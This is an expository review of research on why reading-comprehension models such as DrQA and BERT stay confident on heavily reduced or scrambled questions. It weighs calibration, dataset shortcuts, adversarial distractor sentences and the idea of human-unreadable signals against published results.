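In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, with the same entropy penalty on SQuAD examples damaged in four ways. On their scale, 0 is complete certainty and 11.9 is maximum uncertainty. BERT trained without the penalty scored 1.38 on intact examples, 3.43 when they deleted function words such as "the" and "of", and 7.03 when they deleted the whole question. It was far less certain without a question, so the claim that these models are confident on any nonsense is too broad.

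Penalising confidence on examples without questions raised the model's uncertainty on them to the maximum, but its uncertainty on examples without function words rose only from 3.43 to 3.69. Training the model to be unsure about one kind of damage had not taught it to recognise meaningless input in general. Penalising confidence on all four kinds of damage together mostly worked for all four, although neither this study nor that of Longpre and colleagues found that such retraining made models more robust overall.

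Successful retraining also doesn't prove that the original problem was overconfidence. If DrQA had learned a shortcut that needs only the word "did", penalising confidence on "did" would make it rely on more words, and the reduced questions would get longer in that case too. The experiment shows that a model can learn to be unsure about reduced questions without losing accuracy, and that ordinary training had not taught it to do so.

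### Scrambled text

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested the explanation with nine ways of destroying a text. Some change only the order of the words, such as by shuffling or alphabetizing them. Others delete, repeat or replace the half of the words that matter least to the model by the gradient measure. Crowd workers judged about 94% of the texts in both groups incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. The procedures are fixed, so they avoid the selection built into input reduction.

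The main model was RoBERTa, trained separately on textual entailment, recognising paraphrases and judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives the percentage of damaged texts that received the same label as the original. The last two rows give the model's average confidence.

| | Entailment | Paraphrase | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 79.4 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| Least important half deleted | 69.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
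| Least important half replaced with random words | 63.0 | 69.9 | 78.1 |
| Expected from random guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Confidence on original texts | 98.3 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Confidence on damaged texts | 94.6 | 98.8 | 99.1 |

The agreement figures could reflect reasonable predictions, since a shuffled review that contains "dreadful" is still probably negative, and a person might say so. On entailment, however, crowd workers who tried to reconstruct the damaged sentences chose the correct label only 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the originals. The model's confidence is harder to justify, because it barely changed on any of the tasks. When one review was reduced to "a–n won do to franchise", the model called it negative with 99.96% confidence.

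Better calibration made little difference. Two training methods that discourage extreme probabilities reduced the calibration error on entailment from 0.11 to 0.06 and 0.05, but agreement on reordered text fell by at most two points. Gupta and colleagues also report almost no change in agreement after temperature scaling, but this result is uninformative because temperature scaling can't change a model's label. A more useful test applied temperature scaling and then rejected every input below a confidence threshold. This rejected 58% of the damaged entailment examples and 29% of the damaged paraphrase examples, but it also lowered accuracy on intact entailment examples from 87.3% to 83.4%.

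Training on damaged text worked much better. An entropy penalty like the one Feng and colleagues used reduced agreement on damaged inputs to an average of 35%, although accuracy on normal text dropped by more than a point in some cases. Adding an "invalid" label and training the model to use it gave the best balance. On entailment, the model then recognised 97% of the damaged examples, and its accuracy on intact ones was 85.4%. These results support the idea that the models were confident on nonsense because nobody had trained them otherwise. But the test used the same nine kinds of damage as the training. Gupta and colleagues report that training on one kind can help with others, while Shinoda and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

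Gupta and colleagues think the missing training is only part of the explanation. RoBERTa models trained only on shuffled sentences did almost as well on normal sentences as models trained on normal text. On entailment, they reached about 97% of those models' accuracy. The researchers suspect the models had learned spurious correlations between words and labels.

### Well-calibrated models can still take shortcuts

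Bihani and Rayz (2025) report in *The Reliability Paradox* that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, the opposite of what we would expect if inaccurate confidence were the main problem. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and three related models on eight text-classification datasets, none of which involved question answering. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if at least one of the three words that influenced it most was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data.

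The comparison between models doesn't consistently support their conclusion. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, BERT made the most shortcut-based predictions (67%) and had the lowest calibration error (0.11), which fits their argument. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they require, BERT again made the most shortcut-based predictions (97%) but had by far the highest calibration error (0.39). The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive review, even though that word is a good reason to call the review positive.

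On news articles sorted by topic, all five models made more than 90% of their predictions with shortcuts and had a calibration error of only 0.01. They used shortcuts about as often on tweets that might contain hate speech, but their calibration error was between 0.36 and 0.48. Shortcuts don't hurt the calibration score when they work on the test set, and Bihani and Rayz explain that they usually gave the right topic for a news article but often gave the wrong label for a tweet.

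This is a serious objection to treating good calibration as evidence of good reasoning. It counts less against the claim that models are confident on nonsense because training never covered it, since the study measured calibration on ordinary texts. But it does limit what retraining can achieve. The retrained DrQA was less confident when the question was only "did", but it could still have been using a shortcut on the full question, and its accuracy of 78.03 doesn't rule that out.

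## Second explanation: the data reward shortcuts

Overconfidence doesn't explain why the model still answers reduced questions correctly, but the benchmark might. If most SQuAD questions come with a cue that leads to the answer, a model can score well by learning the cues, and training does little to make it use the rest of the question. Deleting the words it doesn't use would then leave its answer unchanged.

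### Three cues

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) gives an example from SQuAD's article on the film *Spectre*. The first sentence of the passage reports that hackers targeted Sony Pictures in November 2014 and released details of confidential e-mails. The second mentions memos about the film's production, and the third mentions a later statement by the production company Eon. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?"

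| Cue | Rule | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Answer type | Return the only phrase of the kind the question word asks for | "November 2014" is the only date |
| Word overlap | Look in the sentence that shares the most words with the question | The first sentence also mentions hackers, Sony Pictures and e-mails |
| Position | Look where answers usually are | The first sentence contains more SQuAD answers than any other |

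All three rules give the answer November 2014, and so does reading the passage. The rules fail on other questions, such as when Eon issued its statement. The passage doesn't give that date, but the answer-type rule still returns November 2014.

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) combined the first two cues into one rule, which is to choose a span of the right type that is close to important words from the question. One SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives dates for two palaces and the church, so the type alone leaves three candidates, but only "1688-1692" comes right after the church's name.

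They then built a model that knows almost nothing else about the question. It scores every span of up to ten words, from start *s* to end *e*, as

$$g(s, e) = g_{\text{type}}(s, e) + g_{\text{context}}(s, e)$$

The first term compares the span and its immediate surroundings with the question word, or with the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The second measures how many question words, or words similar to them, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The model has no information about how the question's words fit together, so it can't distinguish "Who beat the Broncos?" from "Who did the Broncos beat?" It still reached an F1 of 56.2, while the best single models at the time scored about 78.

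Their second model, FastQA, is a recurrent network very similar to DrQA, which came out at about the same time. It reached 76.3, and the researchers checked by hand how often the type-and-context rule could account for its answers. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence, because a careful reader would also have got the 44 answers right. In one mistake, the question asks for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, the passage gives dates for both the record high and the record low, and FastQA failed to choose the right one.

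### How many questions the cues can answer

To measure the answer-type cue, Sugawara and colleagues gave a recurrent network called BiDAF only the beginning of each SQuAD question.

| What BiDAF received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The full question | 77.2 |
| The first four words | 44.6 |
| The first two words | 25.0 |
| The first word | 14.9 |

For 76.3% of questions, the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question, although the average passage has about five sentences. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

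These results only partly support the second explanation. The opening words of a question, such as "When did", are enough to answer a minority of SQuAD questions. Word overlap narrows the search for most SQuAD questions, but BiDAF also did fairly well when the overlap pointed to the wrong sentence.

Sugawara and colleagues also isolated the 15.7% of questions on which neither cue helped. BiDAF's F1 on these was 45.2. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because a question was included only if BiDAF had scored zero on it with the first two words. In a small manual check that avoids this problem, matching words was enough to answer 59.1% of the valid questions in a sample of 30 easy ones and 21.7% of those in a sample of 30 hard ones.

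About a third of SQuAD's training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those 28,263 examples. It scored 37.48 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions, compared with 85.06 for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. The first-sentence model scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else. Shuffling the sentences in its training passages raised the overall score to 81.90, so the examples contained enough information to teach BERT to find answers elsewhere, but without shuffling it had learned to rely on the answer's position.

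But BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on answers in the first sentence and 88.61 on answers in later sentences. The experiment shows that BERT can easily learn a position cue, but it doesn't show that an ordinary SQuAD model relies on one.

### Removing the question or the passage

A partial-input test measures how well a model does without part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran such tests on five benchmarks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*. They removed the information in the questions by pairing each passage and its answer with a random question. They removed the information in the passages by replacing the text with random words and scattering the candidate answers among those words.

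On some benchmarks, models scored about as well without the passage as with it. On one that removes a word from a sentence in a children's book, a model chose the missing preposition correctly 56.9% of the time without the preceding story and 55.2% with it. On one of the artificial reasoning tasks in the bAbI benchmark, a model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% from the full input.

Removing part of the input lowered scores much more on SQuAD. QANet, a neural network, had an F1 of 79.1 on the full input, 14.8 without the questions and 4.0 without the passages. Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. The scores rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that a model could do well on SQuAD without using the question.

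Without questions, QANet's exact match was 10.9%. If a passage has five questions with five different answers, a model that can't tell which question it is answering will be right at most 20% of the time on average, and QANet reached more than half of that limit. Some spans are therefore much more likely than others to be answers before anyone asks a question, and a model can learn to recognise them.

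Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran similar tests with BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and four other datasets. One of these was TriviaQA, for which trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions and researchers found the passages afterwards. Sen and Saffari trained BERT on normal examples and used damaged ones only for testing.

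| Test examples | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 | F1 on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6 | 58.7 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 70.5 | 38.7 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| First word of the question | 22.8 | 31.8 |
| No question | 49.5 | 30.4 |

BERT's score of 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 without a question is about what it would get by always abstaining, and Sen and Saffari attribute the rise from 22.8 mainly to the unanswerable questions. The score therefore doesn't mean that BERT could answer half of the questions without seeing them. The small effect of shuffling sentences is also weak evidence of a shortcut, since a person could answer most SQuAD questions from a single sentence, wherever it appeared.

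In another test, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to many training questions with random words from the passage. With half of the answers replaced, BERT's F1 on answerable SQuAD questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9. With 90% replaced, it was still 32.1, whereas on TriviaQA it was zero. They conclude that some SQuAD questions are trivially easy. That may be true, but thousands of correct examples remained in the training set, and the random answers contained no consistent rule for the model to learn instead.

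Comparing models trained on the five datasets gave better evidence of shortcuts. More models answered an answerable question correctly when it shared more words with its passage. The effect was reversed for unanswerable questions, where fewer models correctly abstained when the overlap was high. Careful reading could explain the first result, because a question worded like its passage is easier for anyone. The second result suggests that the models treated shared words as a sign that the passage contained an answer.

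A cue can also make a model look as if it understands negation. When Sen and Saffari negated the questions, for instance by changing "Who was" to "Who wasn't", the SQuAD model almost never returned the original answer, while models trained on the other datasets often did. But 85% of the SQuAD training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never", so the model could have learned to abstain whenever a question contained either one.

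### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, altered SQuAD passages so that a model that uses cues would answer differently from one that understands the text. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. They made these sentences in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

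1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
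4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This produced up to five sentences per question, and the main test used the one that led to the model's worst answer. Across 16 published models, which did not include DrQA, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When one sentence was picked at random instead, the average was about 47.

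People did much better. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the main test, partly because taking the worst of up to five results also captures ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence, their F1 was 89.2.

One passage says John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A sentence added to the passage says a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Neither the number nor the game matches the question, but an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

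The errors fit the cues closely. When any of the four models Jia and Liang examined in detail switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it chose words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people who made such errors. The models were more likely to keep the right answer if the original passage repeated a phrase from the question word for word. They also did better on short questions, where changing a word or two leaves the added sentence with few words in common with the question.

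These results show that the models used word overlap and answer type, and that these cues could outweigh details that determine the answer. Ignoring "Broncos" in the Super Bowl question looks like the same failure. But a distracting sentence repeats much of the question, so the experiment doesn't explain how a model can find the right answer when only one or two words of the question remain.

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF with distracting sentences in its training passages. Its F1 on test passages with such sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of each test passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

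### Why training favours shortcuts

A model could learn both the cues and the skills that the questions are supposed to test. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied why models tend to learn the cues instead. They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD examples, one that a model could answer using a cue and one that required recognising a paraphrase.

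One question asks when Luther graduated. In the harder version, the passage says he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The easier version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so the only remaining date is the answer. A second dataset tested word overlap similarly, by including or leaving out a sentence worded like the question.

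BERT learned the easy versions faster. On the answer-type dataset, it reached an F1 of 90% on its training examples after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. Lai and colleagues also blocked part of BERT's last layer and found that 96 of its units were enough for an F1 of 91% on the easy questions, while the hard ones required 384.

They then varied the proportion of easy and hard training questions. BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions was 69% when all its training questions were hard and 55% when 90% were easy. The training set was the same size in both cases, so the model trained mostly on easy questions had only a tenth as many hard ones to learn from, which may explain some of the drop.

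The order in which models learn is more direct evidence. Early in training, scores on easy questions rose much faster than scores on hard ones. The gap between the two later stopped growing and narrowed slightly when 90% of the training questions were hard, but it generally stayed wide when 90% were easy.

Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few that remain affect training too little for the model to learn anything more difficult. This is a guess, and there is some reason to doubt it. The training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few hard questions can still affect training a lot. But a big network can memorise the answers to those questions, which wouldn't help it with new ones.

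A year after their entropy-penalty study, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa compared the three cues in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022). They trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples where answer type, word overlap and position all led to the right answer, then tested them on examples where only one cue worked. Both models did best when that cue was position, on SQuAD and on Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches. The models had also learned the other cues, since they did better when one of those worked than when none did.

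To put a number on how easy each cue is to learn, the researchers used training sets in which only one cue worked. They trained a model on a small portion, tested it on the next portion, added that portion to the training data and started again. The total cost over all portions is

$$L = \sum_n -\log_2 p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer *y*ₙ before training on that example. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three, so a cue that the model learns quickly gives a low total. The table shows the results for SQuAD in thousands of bits.

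| The only cue that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| Word overlap | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |

Position was the easiest cue for BERT, but word overlap was easier for RoBERTa. On Natural Questions, position was clearly the easiest for both.

A shortcut that is easy to learn can also be easy to prevent. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD examples with different shares of counterexamples, where the cue pointed to the wrong place. When the cue was that the answer is in the first sentence, and 70% of the examples were counterexamples, BERT did equally well whether or not the answer was there. About 68% of answers in the full SQuAD training set are outside the first sentence, which may be why Ko and colleagues found no position effect with that set.

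At almost every proportion of counterexamples, BERT did better on examples where word overlap or answer type worked as a cue than on examples where it failed. The questions where a cue works may be easier anyway, so the gap doesn't prove that BERT still relied on the cue. But these are the two cues that work most consistently in SQuAD. By Sugawara and colleagues' measure, word overlap points to the wrong sentence in only about 24% of questions.

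### How much debiasing helps

Debiasing methods try to stop a model from relying on a cue that researchers have already identified. Ko and colleagues did this by combining the model's predictions with those of a second predictor that knows only the cue. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that the answer starts at word *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the second predictor's probability, training uses

$$\hat{p}_i \propto p_i \, b_i^{\,g}$$

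The exponent *g*, which the model learns during training, sets the strength of the second predictor for each example. Because *b*ᵢ already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by favouring it too and has to learn which words in the sentence answer the question. After training, the researchers drop *b*ᵢ and use *p*ᵢ alone.

This method, called LearnedMixin, raised the F1 of BERT trained only on questions answered in the first sentence from 37.48 to 81.64. It made almost no difference to BERT trained on all of SQuAD, which had no position bias to remove.

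In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) tested debiasing on more realistic cases. They split SQuAD's validation questions into two groups for each cue, for example by whether the answer is close to a word from the question in the passage or farther away. They drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and calculated a range for the group's exact-match score. They measured reliance on the cue as the distance between the two ranges, or zero if the ranges overlap.

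The researchers compared three methods with ordinary training. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until both groups are equally common. LearnedMixin works as described above. Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain on examples that the cue can solve. They applied each method to one cue at a time and measured its effect on that cue. They took the human figures from differences among the people who had answered the validation questions.

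| | Average for six cues | Average without answer length | Distance from question words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 4.7 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| People | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

LearnedMixin's average in the first column is lower than the human one, but most of its improvement comes from answer length. Long answers are also harder for people, probably because it is harder to decide where they should begin and end. The human gap on that cue is 13.6 points, larger than BERT's 12.5. With answer length excluded, all three methods leave BERT far more dependent on the cues than people are.

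Distance from question words is the cue on which BERT differs most from people, and it is close to the rule Weissenborn and colleagues described. Only resampling reduced BERT's reliance on this cue, and the reduction was small. Larger models did better without any debiasing. RoBERTa-Large had a gap of 4.8 points on this cue, and Flan-T5, which Google trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had a gap of 1.9.

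Researchers often judge debiasing by a model's scores on other datasets, which can be misleading. Confidence regularisation raised BERT's F1 on three other question-answering datasets by an average of 2.3 points, although it hardly changed BERT's reliance on the cues. LearnedMixin lowered F1 on those datasets by 5.3 points. Mikula and colleagues suspect that the datasets share many of the same cues. In support of this, they found that a RoBERTa model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's cues more than one trained on SQuAD.

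A better test uses questions on which a particular cue fails. Ho and colleagues list the shortage of such public test sets among the main obstacles to progress.

### From available cues to the Tesla answer

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut just because it exists in the data. BERT easily learns to use position, for example, but shows no sign of relying on it when trained on all of SQuAD. Success on partial input doesn't establish reliance on a shortcut either, since a model that can answer without part of the question may still use that part when it is present. The evidence that models use word overlap and answer type is stronger because they make the mistakes that relying on these cues would produce, as they did with Jia and Liang's sentences.

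DrQA's confidence dropped sharply when "Where" was removed from the Broncos question, which suggests that much of that confidence had come from the answer-type cue, in this case the request for a place. But that cue can't explain why DrQA chose Stanford University over San Jose State, which is also a place.

The Tesla question is harder to explain. The word "did" has no match in the passage and doesn't ask for a person, place or date, and the answer is at the end of the passage, not in the first sentence. Nobody has traced which cue produced the answer, so any explanation is conjecture. If DrQA had learned what crowd workers tend to ask about, Tesla's unexpected use of the money would be an obvious candidate, and DrQA may also have associated "did" with questions about someone's actions. A simple test would be to give DrQA other single words with the same passage. If "the" or "when" produced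 the same answer, the cue would probably be in the passage rather than in the word "did".

Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't justify a confidence of 0.91. BiDAF and QANet were usually wrong when they were given so little of the question, so a well-calibrated model should usually have low confidence. Cues in the data could explain why DrQA chose that span, but the first explanation would still be needed to account for its high confidence.

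## Third explanation: the leftover words carry a signal that people cannot read

Longpre and colleagues tested the first two explanations and found no evidence for either. They suggest that reduced questions may keep information that helps a model find the answer but that people can't interpret. If so, DrQA's correct answer to "did" could reflect a real pattern in how questions relate to passages.

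### Six datasets and a random control

The researchers trained DrQA, BERT and XLNet on six question-answering datasets, all in a common format in which every passage contains an answer. The datasets were SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, NewsQA and SearchQA. Crowd workers wrote the questions in HotpotQA and NewsQA, while those in SearchQA come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For some tests, the researchers added six more evaluation datasets, which cover subjects such as biomedicine, film plots and school exams.

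They ran input reduction on 2,000 questions from each of the six main datasets. As a control, they used random fragments of the same questions, cut to the same length as the reduced versions. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Full question | Reduced, BERT | Reduced, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
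| Natural Questions | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA (*Jeopardy!*) | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

DrQA's reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.04 tokens, and the large transformers needed hardly any more. This small difference and BERT's higher confidence on 85% of the reduced questions are the paper's main evidence against poor calibration as the explanation.

### Do different models keep the same words?

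If the leftover words were an accident of one training run, another run should leave different ones. Longpre and colleagues compared reduced questions using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. Suppose one model reduces the Broncos question to "did practice Super ?" and another reduces it to "Where practice Super". They share two tokens out of five, so the similarity is 40%. The version in the paper also handles repeated words:

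$$J(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \min(X_i, Y_i)}{\sum_i \max(X_i, Y_i)}$$

Here *X*ᵢ and *Y*ᵢ are the numbers of times that word *i* occurs in each text.

The researchers trained ten models on SQuAD with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They compared the models in five pairs and also compared different types of model.

| Reduced SQuAD questions compared | Average similarity | Identical |
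|---|---|---|
| Same type of model, different seeds | 57.1% | 33.6% |
| DrQA and BERT | 32.1% | 9.9% |
| BERT and XLNet | 29.8% | 9.9% |
| DrQA and XLNet | 26.0% | 7.2% |
| Two sets of random fragments | 13.8% | 0.9% |

The overlap is far too high to be chance, although it drops by almost half when the type of model changes. Training on a different dataset also lowers it. When BERT models trained on the other five datasets reduced SQuAD questions, their fragments had an average similarity of 35.0% to the SQuAD-trained model's, compared with 12.8% for random fragments. On SearchQA questions, the figures were 16.0% and 11.6%.

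This is good evidence that the leftover words are not arbitrary. But it fits the second explanation as well as the third, because models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcuts.

### Reduced questions that work for other models

The transfer test is the paper's main argument against shortcuts. A model trained on NewsQA reduces NewsQA questions, for example, and a model trained on SQuAD then tries to answer them. If the reduced questions worked only because of quirks in NewsQA, the SQuAD model should do no better on them than on random fragments. Longpre and colleagues measured how much of the gap between random fragments and full questions the reduced questions closed:

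$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{F_1(\text{reduced}) - F_1(\text{random})}{F_1(\text{full}) - F_1(\text{random})}$$

These are four of the thirty combinations for BERT, including the highest and the lowest:

| Model trained on | Questions from | Full | Reduced | Random | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | HotpotQA | 56.53 | 48.58 | 14.49 | 81% |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 78.16 | 61.32 | 22.78 | 70% |
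| SQuAD | NewsQA | 52.62 | 30.93 | 17.46 | 38% |
| HotpotQA | SearchQA | 38.90 | 20.66 | 15.20 | 23% |

The average over all thirty is 46.6%. The same formula gives an average of about 31% for the paper's XLNet scores, and in two combinations XLNet did worse on the reduced questions than on random fragments. The paper describes models from other datasets as doing "nearly as well" on reduced questions as on full ones, which is too strong, since more than half of the gap remained on average. Still, the BERT models did better on the reduced questions than on random fragments in every combination.

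People also did better on the reduced questions than on random fragments. On 100 SQuAD questions, their F1 was 41.6 on BERT's reduced versions, 26.5 on random fragments, and 91.2 on full questions. The reduced questions closed 23% of the gap between random fragments and full questions for people, and an average of 56% for BERT models trained on other datasets. So people can use some of the information in the leftover words, and the third explanation only has to account for the rest.

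### What happens when training discourages it

If models answer reduced questions using cues that work in only one dataset, a model that no longer uses those cues should do better on other datasets. Longpre and colleagues trained BERT on equal numbers of full and reduced questions and applied an entropy penalty like Feng and colleagues' to the reduced ones. The table shows the change in F1 compared with ordinary training. The last column is for Adversarial SQuAD, which contains Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

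| Training set | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 | −0.6 |

The penalty made the reduced questions longer and easier to read. People's exact match score on them rose from 32.0 to 43.5. But the models got slightly worse on other datasets, as they would if the penalty had removed something useful.

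The 3.1-point gain for SQuAD-trained models is evidence for the opposite. Distracting sentences mislead models that rely on word overlap and answer type, so the penalty may have made BERT rely on these cues less. This is only one of six results, but it is the one in which the training and test questions come from the same dataset.

The losses on other datasets could also be a side effect of the penalty. Shinoda and colleagues penalised RoBERTa for being confident on SQuAD passages whose sentences were in random order. Its F1 stayed at about 91 on normal SQuAD questions but fell from 61.8 to 17.5 on Natural Questions. Sentences in random order are unlikely to contain a signal that RoBERTa needed for Natural Questions. More likely, the model had learned to give low confidence on any passage that looked different from a normal SQuAD paragraph.

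### The comparison with adversarial images

Longpre and colleagues compare their results with a theory about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. When the inputs are images, the changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes exploit patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the mistakes as flaws in the networks.

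They define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. With two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after the most harmful small change *δ*:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

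Adversarial examples, on this theory, come from features that are useful but not robust.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until a network put it in a chosen category, then gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", so to a person the training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the new labels had been chosen at random. It still got 43.7% right when each category had been given a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content always suggested the wrong answer. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. The new networks had apparently learned to recognise real categories from patterns that people can't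 see. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both are likely to have learned the same patterns.

Like these patterns, reduced questions work for more than one model even though people can't interpret them. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the unreadable patterns alone and tested them on normal images. Longpre and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would be to train a model on reduced questions alone and test it on full ones, so their evidence that the fragments contain something useful is weaker.

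Later research has also narrowed the theory. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the unreadable features with three other training methods, including one in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. With the least successful method, the unreadable features gave 31% of the accuracy of normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% for features that people can see. They concluded that the unreadable features are more like shortcuts for one way of training.

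Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the mislabelled-picture experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but found that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network instead of patterns in the data. They identified these by checking whether an altered image also affected copies of the network trained from other seeds. Reduced questions from different seeds were 57.1% similar, so both data patterns and network quirks could play a part in language too.

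*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes the image experiment closest to input reduction. Carter and colleagues deleted the least important pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures until 5% remained. One network correctly classified 92.5% of both the full pictures and the fragments, while people correctly classified only 19.2% of similar fragments. New networks trained only on such fragments also reached 92.5% accuracy on fragments of unseen pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain patterns that are statistically valid across the benchmark but spurious.

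A signal can therefore be real and still be a shortcut. To be more than a shortcut, the signal in the leftover words would have to lead to correct answers even where the usual cues fail. The experiment may also have a flaw. Which pixels were kept depended on the original network's own prediction, so their arrangement may have revealed the category to the new networks.

Text that people can't read can carry meaning for language models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scrambled sentences and then replaced tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that best allowed two language models to reconstruct the original. Five other models, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about invented facts using the resulting gibberish. They averaged 80% correct, compared with 98% using the original sentences and 54% using sentences that had only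 been scrambled and padded with symbols. But the search was designed to preserve meaning, and the published examples still contain many of the original keywords. Input reduction deletes words without trying to preserve meaning, and a word such as "did" can convey very little of the original question.

### When no words are left

According to Longpre and colleagues, the most common reduced question in SQuAD is the empty string, which accounts for 40% of cases. An empty question can't carry a signal, so the answer must come from the passage and from what the model learned in training about likely answers.

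The 40% figure is probably much too high. The limit of roughly 20% on QANet's accuracy without questions applies here too, because a model that sees no question gives only one answer per passage. When Shinoda and colleagues deleted the question from SQuAD examples, F1 was only 10.2 for BERT and 11.3 for RoBERTa. The figure also conflicts with the paper's own control. Deleting every word at random gives the same empty question, so if BERT was about as accurate on these questions as on the others, they alone would have given the control an F1 of

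$$0.40 \times 87.74 \approx 35$$

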